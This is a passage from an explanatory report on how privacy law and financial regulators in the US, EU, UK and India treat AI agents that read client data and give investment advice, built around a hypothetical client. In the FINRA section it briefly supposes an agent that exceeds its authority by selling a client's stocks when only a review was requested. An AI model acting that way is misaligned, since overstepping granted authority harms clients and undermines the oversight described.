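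Under Regulation S-P's section on reuse, an outside company that receives data under one of the exceptions may generally use it only for the activity that justified the exception. If connecting Ana's accounts counts as a disclosure by the broker at her direction, the limit might apply to the AI company too, and training a model on her records would be hard to defend. A regulator would have to pursue this argument, because US courts have generally held that customers cannot sue under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

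Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. It must also follow data minimisation and purpose limitation, keep the data no longer than necessary and be able to prove its compliance. A firm that managed Ana's portfolio in Dublin would need several legal bases.

| Use of Ana's data | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|
| Managing her portfolio | Necessary for her contract |
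| Asking the questions that investment law requires | Legal obligation |
| Detecting a stolen login | Legitimate interests, which the firm must weigh against hers |
| Training a general model on her chats | Legitimate interests or her consent |
| Acting on her illness | Explicit consent, in addition to one of the ordinary bases |

Data minimisation would make it hard for the Dublin firm to justify sending an AI supplier the client's account numbers and two years of transactions if it needed only a target for the share of her portfolio held in stocks. A US firm could lawfully send the same file, provided it secured the transfer and oversaw the supplier.

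The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has applied this principle to agents. Its *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report, rejects giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful in future. The main argument for letting an agent read Ana's raw transactions is that something unexpected might turn up, and the ICO's position comes close to ruling that argument out.

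Some companies that the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see, while others argued that wide access lets agents learn and give more personal results. The ICO expects developers to select an agent's tools and databases carefully, mask personal information and ask permission before the agent reads it. It also warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and "helping with your finances" may be such a purpose. The ICO has said that the report is not guidance and does not set out its regulatory expectations, but the minimisation principle is binding law.

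### Illness inferred from payments

The GDPR gives special protection to "special category" data, which includes data about health, religious belief and sexual orientation. An organisation needs one of a short list of justifications to use such data, and a contract is not among them. The contract that lets a firm use Ana's mortgage details therefore doesn't let it use information about her cancer treatment. Explicit consent is the justification that best fits a private adviser.

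It is less clear that a payment to a clinic is health data. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories of personal data broadly. In 2022 it held that the published name of someone's partner could count, because it allows an inference about sexual orientation. In 2024, in the German pharmacy case *Lindenapotheke*, it held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. By that reasoning, the possibility that Ana is paying for her mother's care would not by itself exclude the payments.

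The practical argument against this is that almost every bank statement includes a payment to a pharmacy, a church or a union, so a strict reading would require explicit consent for ordinary banking. One way to avoid that result is to look at how the organisation uses the record. A bank that stores the clinic's name to process a payment doesn't use the health information, but an agent that reads the name and lowers Ana's stock share because she may be ill does. This distinction seems better for financial advice, though the court's judgments leave less room for it than firms would like.

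The ICO says an organisation should assess whether its agent could infer special category data, even when the agent's task has nothing to do with health. If the agent could, the organisation must either have a valid justification and tell people about the possibility, or use technical measures to stop the agent from inferring such data. The software that replaces Ana's transactions with one monthly total would be such a measure.

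Explicit consent is weak protection if a client has to give it to get any service. The ICO doubts explicit consent will work for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for example between a service that uses their sensitive data to personalise answers and one that works without it. Ana's adviser could offer that choice by letting her state her cash needs without giving the reason.

### Who is responsible

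The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's instructions. A controller must have a legal basis for using the data, inform people and answer their requests. A processor has fewer duties, mainly to follow instructions, keep the data secure and report breaches to the controller.

If Ana's advice firm in Dublin paid for a business version of a model, the firm would normally be the controller and the AI company its processor. The AI company would become a controller for any use it chose itself, such as training on her file. If Ana connected her own accounts, her broker would remain the controller of its records and the AI company would be the controller of its copy, as Finary tells users about its own connections. An aggregator such as Plaid is usually the controller of at least some of its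 data, though its role depends on its contracts.

Ana would have no such duties, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. That exemption would not cover the AI company, which would owe duties even to the friends whose names appear in her transactions, although they never agreed to anything.

These roles are harder to assign when several agents cooperate. The ICO's January report identifies the division of responsibility along the supply chain as one of the new risks that agents create (summarised in Lewis Silkin, 2026). Suppose the firm's agent asks another company's tax agent for an estimate, and the tax agent decides on its own to request Ana's purchase history. The tax company has probably decided how to use the data, which would make it a controller, but its contract might describe it as a processor. Under the GDPR, the company's conduct counts for more than the contract's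 label.

The ICO says some organisation is always responsible. In its view, agents are not legal entities, and a developer or user that can't fully control an agent still decides whether to deploy it. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

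A controller must carry out an impact assessment before starting a high-risk use of personal data. It describes the planned use, why it is necessary, the risks to people, and the measures that will reduce them. A firm would almost certainly need one for an advice agent that read the bank records of thousands of clients, because the agent would systematically evaluate people's finances and encounter health data on a large scale. If the assessment showed a high risk that the firm couldn't reduce, the firm would have to consult the regulator before using the agent.

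A firm could use the portfolio formula in its assessment to show which facts can change a recommendation, and would then have to explain why its agent reads any others. US law has no general equivalent of this assessment, although the Safeguards Rule requires a security risk assessment.

### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, with no real human involvement, and that have a legal effect on someone or "similarly significantly" affect them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, express a view and contest the result. The contract exception isn't enough if the decision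 uses special category data.

The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, who then asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights of the factors, calling them a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

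In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every applicant with a poor score. The Court of Justice was concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, because the lender could not explain how the bureau had calculated the score and the bureau could say that it had decided nothing.

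The reasoning in *SCHUFA* could apply to companies that sell risk scores or run models for human advisers. If Ana's adviser accepted a model's recommended stock share for nearly every client, the recommendation could count as the decision, even if he signed off on it. For the decision to be his, he would have to understand the recommendation, have the authority to reject it and sometimes do so. But *SCHUFA* concerned a refusal of credit, which everyone agreed was significant, so it doesn't determine whether a change to a portfolio is also significant.

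#### Whether rebalancing Ana's portfolio counts

Automatic rebalancing covers very different trades, and the portfolio formula shows how much each could affect her.

| What happens | Trade | Effect on Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Her stock share drifts from 65% to 67%, and the service restores it | Sells about $3,600 | Worth about $3 a year by the cost formula |
| The service decides she is much more cautious and moves her to 40% | Sells $45,000 | About $2,250 a year less expected return, and possibly tax |
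| The service wrongly lowers her γ from 3 to 2 and moves her to 98% | Buys about $59,000 | About $18,000 more lost if stocks fall by 30% |

The first trade is clearly not significant, because it carries out a choice she has already made and hardly anyone would notice if the service skipped it.

There are several reasons to think the other two aren't significant either. Ana still owns all her money after the trade and can tell the service to reverse it, whereas a refused loan keeps someone from getting a home or a business. The lost return of $2,250 also overstates the harm, since she gets a safer portfolio in exchange. By the cost formula, an error that size harms her by about $430 a year, less than half a percent of her salary. Markets also move portfolios by larger amounts without anyone making a decision.

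The arguments on the other side are stronger for large changes. The official 2018 European guidelines on Article 22 include, as a factor, whether a decision could have a prolonged effect on someone's circumstances, and they list financial circumstances among the examples. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance does too, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. The $180,000 is Ana's retirement savings, and she has 13 years to live with an error. Reversing the trade doesn't recover tax already paid or a loss from a crash before she noticed. An extra loss of $18,000 is more than two months of her salary.

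Ana's agreement to automatic management doesn't help the firm either, because it doesn't change the effect on her savings. Her agreement is relevant to whether an exception applies.

The most defensible reading is that routine trades back to an agreed target fall outside Article 22, while a large automated change to the target itself probably falls within it. The relevant decision would then be the score that sets the target, and the many small trades that follow would only carry it out. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on an investment portfolio, so a firm could reasonably argue that a moderate change to the target falls outside Article 22.

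If Article 22 applies, the contract exception will usually permit the change, because automated management is the service Ana bought. She would gain the right to have a person review the new target. The main practical effect is that the service would need her explicit consent if it cut her stocks because it noticed 24 payments to a cancer clinic. It would not need that consent if it acted on a cash need she entered herself without giving a reason.

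A service that only proposes trades can avoid the rule if Ana considers each proposal and makes the decision herself. If she approves 416 a year without reading them, a regulator could reasonably ask whether she is really making the decisions.

#### The UK's looser rule

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. An organisation can now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal bases, including its legitimate interests. According to CMS, it must tell people how it uses automation and let them contest a decision and obtain human intervention.

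The old restrictions largely survive for special category data. According to Slaughter and May, the rules are more onerous when a decision involves such data and more relaxed when it doesn't. For Ana in London, the clinic payments could therefore change which rules apply.

| | EU | UK since February 2026 | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change based on her balances and questionnaire | Needs a contract, a law or explicit consent | Allowed with safeguards | No general restriction |
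| Same change based on an illness inferred from payments | Normally needs explicit consent | Normally needs explicit consent | No general restriction |
| Right to human review under data-protection law | Yes | Yes | No |

This gives British firms a strong reason to keep health data away from the software that sets the target. A firm that let its agent read raw transactions would have to show that the clinic payments did not affect the result, and the model's own explanation would be weak evidence of that.

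From January 2027, businesses must comply with the main requirements of California's new rules on automated decisions. The rules define financial services to include loans, deposit accounts and payments but not investment management, so they would probably not cover rebalancing. Ana's protection in the US comes mainly from the duties that financial regulators impose on firms, such as the duty to recommend suitable investments.

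### What regulators are still deciding

The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the call is not binding, but that the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law.

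Several of its 30 requests for evidence concern problems Ana would face. According to Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, the ICO asked how companies keep one user's session separate from another's, and what developers should tell the companies that deploy their agents about who is controller and who is processor. It also asked about summaries that show people, after a task, what an agent did and whose data it used. Such a summary could show Ana that a fund-research company had received her retirement date, which she can't learn from a trade notification.

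The ICO also wants evidence on tamper-evident logs that record which agent took each action. Logs that refer to a dated version of Ana's profile could serve this purpose without conflicting with data minimisation.

On the day it opened the call, the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed their data practices or promised to. The changes made or promised include clearer explanations of how the companies train models on personal information and better ways for people to exercise their rights (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The ICO has said it will check that the companies keep their promises. It accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an unsolved problem.

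The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, concludes that language models and agents create no new data-protection requirements for online advertising. The ICO says people need to understand how their prompts or inferred interests may affect the ads they see. If ChatGPT showed ads beside British users' finance chats, OpenAI would have to explain how those chats may affect the ads. The ICO also tells organisations to get evidence of their suppliers' controls instead of relying only on contracts. That advice applies equally well to a financial adviser choosing an AI company.

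The EU's main opinion on AI and personal data, which its board of national regulators issued in December 2024, deals with models more than agents. It says companies can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data. If a model had been trained on Ana's chats and someone could extract them, the GDPR could apply to the model itself.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would allow a company to automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help firms that rebalance portfolios. Another would extend the deadline for reporting breaches to regulators from 72 to 96 hours and require reports only for high-risk breaches. A third would make the definition of personal data depend more clearly on whether the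 organisation holding the data can identify the person.

The member states have resisted parts of this. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. But a later text from June kept a new definition of personal data and added a safeguard for coded data passed to third parties, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. The separate amendments to the EU's AI Act reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), while the data-protection half moved more slowly.

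The definition of personal data matters when firms send a model codes and ranges instead of names and balances. The Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An AI company that received only RETIREMENT_1 and a salary range might therefore have no GDPR duties for that data, while Ana's adviser, who holds the key, would keep all of his. A clearer definition would encourage firms to code their clients' data, but it could also leave Ana without rights against the AI company if someone identified her from a unique combination of ranges.

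## What financial regulators expect of automated advice

Financial regulators supervise the advice clients receive, and their rules apply only to services that legally count as giving it. Firms offering those services must act in the client's interest, keep records and answer to examiners. A company whose service doesn't legally count as advice can read the same accounts and discuss the same trades without these duties.

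### What counts as regulated advice

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone who, for pay and as a business, advises others about the value of securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, or whether to buy or sell them. Robo-advisers meet this definition because they charge a fee, sell advice as their business and choose funds for each client. Under SEC staff guidance from 2017, robo-advisers owe clients the same duty as human advisers do.

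The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial magazines. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to Lowe's investment newsletters, even though the SEC had revoked his firm's registration as an adviser. Every subscriber got the same commentary, which wasn't tailored to anyone's portfolio. An AI assistant that explains index funds resembles those newsletters, but one that reads a client's holdings and recommends changes looks much more like an adviser.

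EU law defines investment advice more narrowly, as a personal recommendation about particular investments, so the same conversation could count as advice in one jurisdiction but not in another.

| Answer to Ana | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| People in their fifties often hold fewer stocks than younger people | Probably outside | Outside |
| You have 83% in stocks and should have about 65% | Probably inside | Probably outside, because it names no investment |
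| Sell $52,000 of your stock fund and buy this bond fund | Inside | Inside |

The US column assumes that the company gives such answers for pay and as a business. An AI company could dispute that, since most subscribers pay for help with writing, coding and other tasks. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment-management division, said in February 2026 that it was still an open question whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026).

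Britain's Financial Conduct Authority says that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated advice. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026). He describes testing the FCA's view by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, though he acknowledges legal complications.

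None of these definitions depends on how much client data a service reads. An assistant could load two years of Ana's transactions, discuss her mortgage and her illness, and stay outside the EU definition by never naming a fund. The company running it would still hold as much information about her as an adviser would.

### What a client loses outside it

According to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026), financial regulation assumes that a licensed adviser owes the client a duty of care and carries insurance against mistakes. In Britain, a client can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a compensation scheme pays up to £85,000 if an advice firm fails and can't meet a claim. US brokers must accept arbitration when a customer demands it.

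Suppose bad advice costs Ana $18,000. If it came from a registered adviser, she could claim that the firm had breached its duty, and the Advisers Act voids any contract term that waives the act's protections. If it came from ChatGPT, her claim could be limited by OpenAI's consumer terms, which have capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. For a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month, that is $240. She would have to sue to find out whether a court would enforce the cap.

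OpenAI and Anthropic say that their finance features help people understand their money and do not replace professional advice. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, also forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional takes part. This caution has some basis, as experts interviewed for *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (Bisaha, 2026) thought that chatbots could get the fundamentals right but might struggle with nuanced questions.

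Critics reply that people treat the answers as advice however they are labelled. The FCA found that more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice, PYMNTS reports. A disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with a product that asks for a user's account information to tailor its answers. In US law, the label matters little if the service does what an adviser does.

Privacy is one argument for leaving general assistants outside the regulatory boundary, because a firm inside it has to collect enough of the client's profile to judge suitability. If regulators treated every chatbot as an adviser, chatbots would have to ask millions of people for their income, debts and family circumstances before answering. The argument is weak for a service that already has the data. The case for regulation is therefore strongest for connected assistants and weakest when someone types a general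 question.

Britain has tried something between the two. The FCA's rules on "targeted support", which it set to begin in April 2026, let authorised firms make ready-made suggestions to groups of people with similar circumstances. A firm might suggest the same thing to everyone in their fifties with a large cash balance. The firm needs only enough information to place Ana in a group, so she would disclose less, but the suggestion would fit her less closely.

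### FINRA on AI agents

FINRA first discussed AI agents in its December 2025 annual oversight report (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). The FINRA report lists several risks (FINRA, 2025), four of which apply directly to a client like Ana.

An agent may act without a person checking or approving its actions. It may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, for example by selling Ana's stocks when her adviser asked only for a review. Its reasoning may involve so many steps that nobody can trace why it sold. An agent that works with sensitive data may unintentionally store, disclose or misuse it.

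FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access and data handling, where a person should oversee it, and how to track its actions and restrict its behaviour. For generative AI in general, it mentions testing for privacy as well as accuracy, storing prompts and answers, and recording which version of a model the firm used and when.

Some of FINRA's most useful advice on client data appears elsewhere in its report. In the section on outside suppliers, FINRA describes contracts that bar suppliers from putting customers' sensitive information into open-source AI tools, procedures for getting data back or having it destroyed when a contract ends, and checks on the supplier's own suppliers. In the section on technology, it recommends giving every account, including those that software uses, only the access it needs. If an agent works through an adviser's login, it can open the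 file of every client that adviser serves. If the agent had its own login, the firm could limit it to Ana's file for one session.

FINRA says that the report creates no new requirements and does not require firms to adopt the practices in it. But FINRA's existing rules on supervision, communications and records apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker whose agent emailed Ana's file to a stranger could not defend itself on the grounds that FINRA has no rule on agents.

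In January 2026, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA's Greg Ruppert, described agents that firms had begun to explore, including ones that talk to users, watch for fraud, and devise and execute trades. Ruppert asked firms for feedback to inform future guidance. No formal rule changes had appeared by then, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

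FINRA was more specific in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA's suggested practices include limiting agents' access to systems, logging their activity in detail, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or change accounts.

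That last suggestion would rule out trading agents if every firm followed it, so it is best read as a cautious starting point. It protects Ana's money, but limiting the systems an agent can access does more for her privacy. Both suggestions concern agents that a broker runs. An agent that Ana connects herself belongs to another company, which FINRA doesn't supervise.

### The SEC's position

The SEC, which regulates investment advisers and oversees FINRA, has no rule written for AI advice and relies on existing duties. An adviser must act in the client's best interest, and a broker must meet Regulation Best Interest when it makes a recommendation.

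In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics", meaning technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour, but did not adopt it. The rule would have required firms to identify any use of such technology that put their own interests ahead of their investors' and eliminate the effect.

Suppose Ana's broker earns money whenever she trades, and its software learns that she opens the app after a market fall. If the software sent her trading suggestions then, the firm would be profiting from her data at her expense. The SEC's proposed rule would have required the firm to stop this, while disclosure alone might have been enough under other rules. Critics objected that the proposal defined the technology it covered so broadly that it would include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 and said any future action would need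 a new proposal. Ana's broker would still have to put her interests first when making a recommendation, but a well-timed notification that recommends nothing specific is harder to challenge.

The SEC's examinations are now a better guide to its expectations than its rulemaking is. AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities* reports that, for the fiscal year that began in October 2025, examiners planned to review whether firms describe their AI accurately and supervise it adequately, and whether automated advice matches investors' profiles and the firms' disclosures.

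The SEC (2026) published its 2027 examination priorities on 23 October, and they include "super intelligence" and the protection of customer information. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains that an executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. She cites the law firm MoFo's observation that the earlier list stressed what firms said about their AI, while the new one gives more weight to how they defend themselves against attackers who use it. MoFo also expects examiners to test whether the breach-response plans required by Regulation S-P work in practice.

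Examiners still plan to check whether a product's liquidity, volatility, time horizon and costs fit the client's profile, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. If a robo-adviser put a client into a fund that she couldn't sell for five years, an examiner could compare that with her recorded need for cash.

Many firms may not be ready. In August, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few had clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how suppliers should handle cybersecurity.

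The SEC has addressed agents that act on their own only in remarks. Daly said in January that advisers could use AI in deciding how to vote clients' shares, but that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). The same concern applies at least as strongly to a model that sells a client's retirement savings. In February he said that worries about liability were slowing firms' adoption of AI, though he thought the difficulties "should not be insurmountable" (Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications*, 2026).

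Members of both chambers of Congress introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act in July 2025. The bill would loosen the rules for experiments by letting firms test AI projects under alternative terms agreed with their regulator. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. FINRA is separately reviewing its rulebook, including how its rules fit the modern workplace, and expects to make changes over time.

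### Delphia and false claims about client data

The SEC can punish false statements about AI without an AI-specific rule. In March 2024, it settled such a case against Delphia, a Toronto company registered in the US as an investment adviser. Between 2019 and 2023, Delphia told the public and the SEC that it used artificial intelligence and its clients' data to choose investments. It invited clients to share information such as their social-media and spending records for that purpose.

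The SEC found that Delphia had no such system. In 2021, the company admitted to examiners that it had not used its clients' data or built an algorithm to do so, but it kept making the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. On the same day, another adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 over its claims about AI.

Delphia did less with its clients' data than it claimed, whereas privacy complaints usually concern companies that do more than they admit. Its clients were still worse off, because they had handed over personal records for a benefit that didn't exist. If an adviser needs only the facts that could change its recommendation, Delphia needed none of that data.

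The law the SEC enforced against Delphia also applies to firms that understate their use of client data. If Ana's adviser promised that no outside AI company would see her file and then sent it to one, the promise would be a misleading statement to a client. The SEC could prove this more easily than it could prove that the firm had collected too much data, because an examiner would only have to compare the promise with the firm's logs.

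A $225,000 penalty would do little to deter a large broker. The SEC learned the truth about Delphia by examining it, so it may catch fewer false claims about AI if examiners now spend less time on them. The deterrent also applies only to companies the SEC regulates. The Federal Trade Commission would normally handle false promises from the maker of a general assistant.

### Europe, Britain and India

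In May 2024 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a statement with guidance on applying MiFID II to AI in investment services for ordinary clients. The statement adds no new obligations. ESMA's main point is that firms are responsible for their decisions, whether people or software make them. It expects firms to tell clients clearly how they use AI, test the systems that assess suitability, protect sensitive client information and keep records of their use of AI.

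The statement also covers staff who use public tools such as ChatGPT, whether or not their managers know about it. If an adviser at a Dublin firm pastes Ana's notes into a personal account, the firm can't treat that as a purely private lapse. ESMA would ask what the firm had done to control such use.

The EU's AI Act classes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI, but not giving investment advice. A bank that used AI to score loan applicants would have to meet demanding requirements on data quality, logging and human oversight. Those requirements would not apply to a robo-adviser that decided how to invest a client's savings, unless the European Commission added that use to the high-risk list.

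The stronger reason to treat investment advice differently from judging creditworthiness is that MiFID II already regulates investment advice closely. The size of the possible harm is a weaker reason, since a bad portfolio could cost Ana more than a refused credit card. An assistant that gives investment advice could still end up judging creditworthiness if it adds a feature. For example, OpenAI plans to work with Intuit to have ChatGPT estimate a user's chance of getting a credit card, and doing that for an EU user might count.

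The high-risk duties may also arrive later than planned, as the Commission's proposed amendments would let those for credit scoring start as late as December 2027. A company that offers a chatbot, including one that gives financial advice, must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

Britain has no AI-specific rules for financial firms. The FCA relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable. It also lets firms test AI products with its support. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

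Firms can't escape the FCA's approach by changing technology, which is an advantage. But the Consumer Duty doesn't directly address whether a firm's agent may read raw bank transactions. The data-protection regulator gives a clearer answer.

India has the most explicit rule on client data. Since December 2024, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has held investment advisers who use AI tools to any extent solely responsible for the security, confidentiality and integrity of client data. Advisers are also responsible for any advice based on the tools' output, and must tell clients how much they use AI. In February 2025, SEBI applied a similar rule to the other businesses it regulates, such as brokers.

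If Ana's adviser were in Mumbai and an AI supplier leaked her file, the adviser would still be responsible. US rules put more weight on whether the firm oversaw its supplier properly. The Indian rule gives advisers a stronger reason to send suppliers less data, because documenting their oversight does not excuse a leak. The rule does not protect a client who gives her data directly to an assistant, since it binds only the businesses SEBI regulates.

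### Keeping records and deleting data

Regulators can check advice only if firms keep evidence of it. A US broker must keep the account record, which includes the client's profile, for at least six years after the account closes. Advisers must keep most records of their advice for at least five years. EU firms generally keep records of client communications for five years, or seven if the regulator asks.

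If Ana instead closes her brokerage account on 1 March 2027 and asks the firm to delete her data, the firm must still keep her account record until at least 1 March 2033. The GDPR's right to erasure would not help her in Dublin, because it exempts data that the law requires an organisation to keep.

The exception covers only what the law requires, so a firm can't use it to keep everything its agent happened to read.

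| What the firm holds | After Ana asks for deletion |
|---|---|
| The profile version behind each recommendation | Keep for the legal period |
| The recommendation, the reasons for it and the order | Keep for the legal period |
| Her messages about the advice | Keep, including anything she wrote about her illness |
| Raw card payments that played no part in the advice | Delete |
| The agent's memory notes | Delete, if the official record already has what it needs |
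| Marketing notes, such as "may want an annuity" | Delete |
| Prompts and the model's working text | Unclear |

The last row is the most problematic. Daly has acknowledged that the SEC has not clarified which electronic communications its record-keeping rule covers (MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI*, 2026). A cautious US firm will therefore keep every prompt, and a prompt may contain Ana's whole file.

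FINRA also suggests that firms store prompts and answers, but this isn't a legal requirement. A European firm in the same position would need another reason to refuse Ana's request. The GDPR lets it keep what it needs to defend itself against legal claims, but that would more easily justify keeping the prompt behind a disputed trade than every prompt from six years of routine checks.

What the agent reads largely determines what the firm must keep. If the agent lowered Ana's stock share after detecting 24 payments to a cancer clinic, the payments would be part of the reason for the advice, and the firm might have to keep records of them for years. If she had instead entered a cash need of $28,800 over four years, the record would contain that figure and no diagnosis. Free-text chat is harder to control because a client can mention her treatment in any message about her portfolio. A firm can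 reduce the problem by asking for cash needs in a form before the chat begins.

A firm can restrict how the records it has to keep are used. For example, it can move a former client's file into an archive that agents can't search and that is excluded from training, and let staff open the file only for a complaint or an examination. It should set the deletion date when it stores the record, because staff are likely to forget years later.

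Encryption can make deletion effective. Many firms keep records in storage that doesn't allow changes, and copies also remain in backups. If the firm encrypts records and destroys the key when the legal retention period ends, every copy becomes unreadable at once. Because some records expire earlier than others, the firm needs a separate key for each client, record type and year. It must also keep the relevant keys while a dispute or investigation is open.

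Until then, SEC examiners can also read the archive. Hunter reports that they plan to use AI tools of their own, though the agency says these should supplement their judgement rather than replace it. Ana's old profile could therefore pass through another AI system after she has left the firm, without her having any say. A shorter record would expose less of her information to that system.
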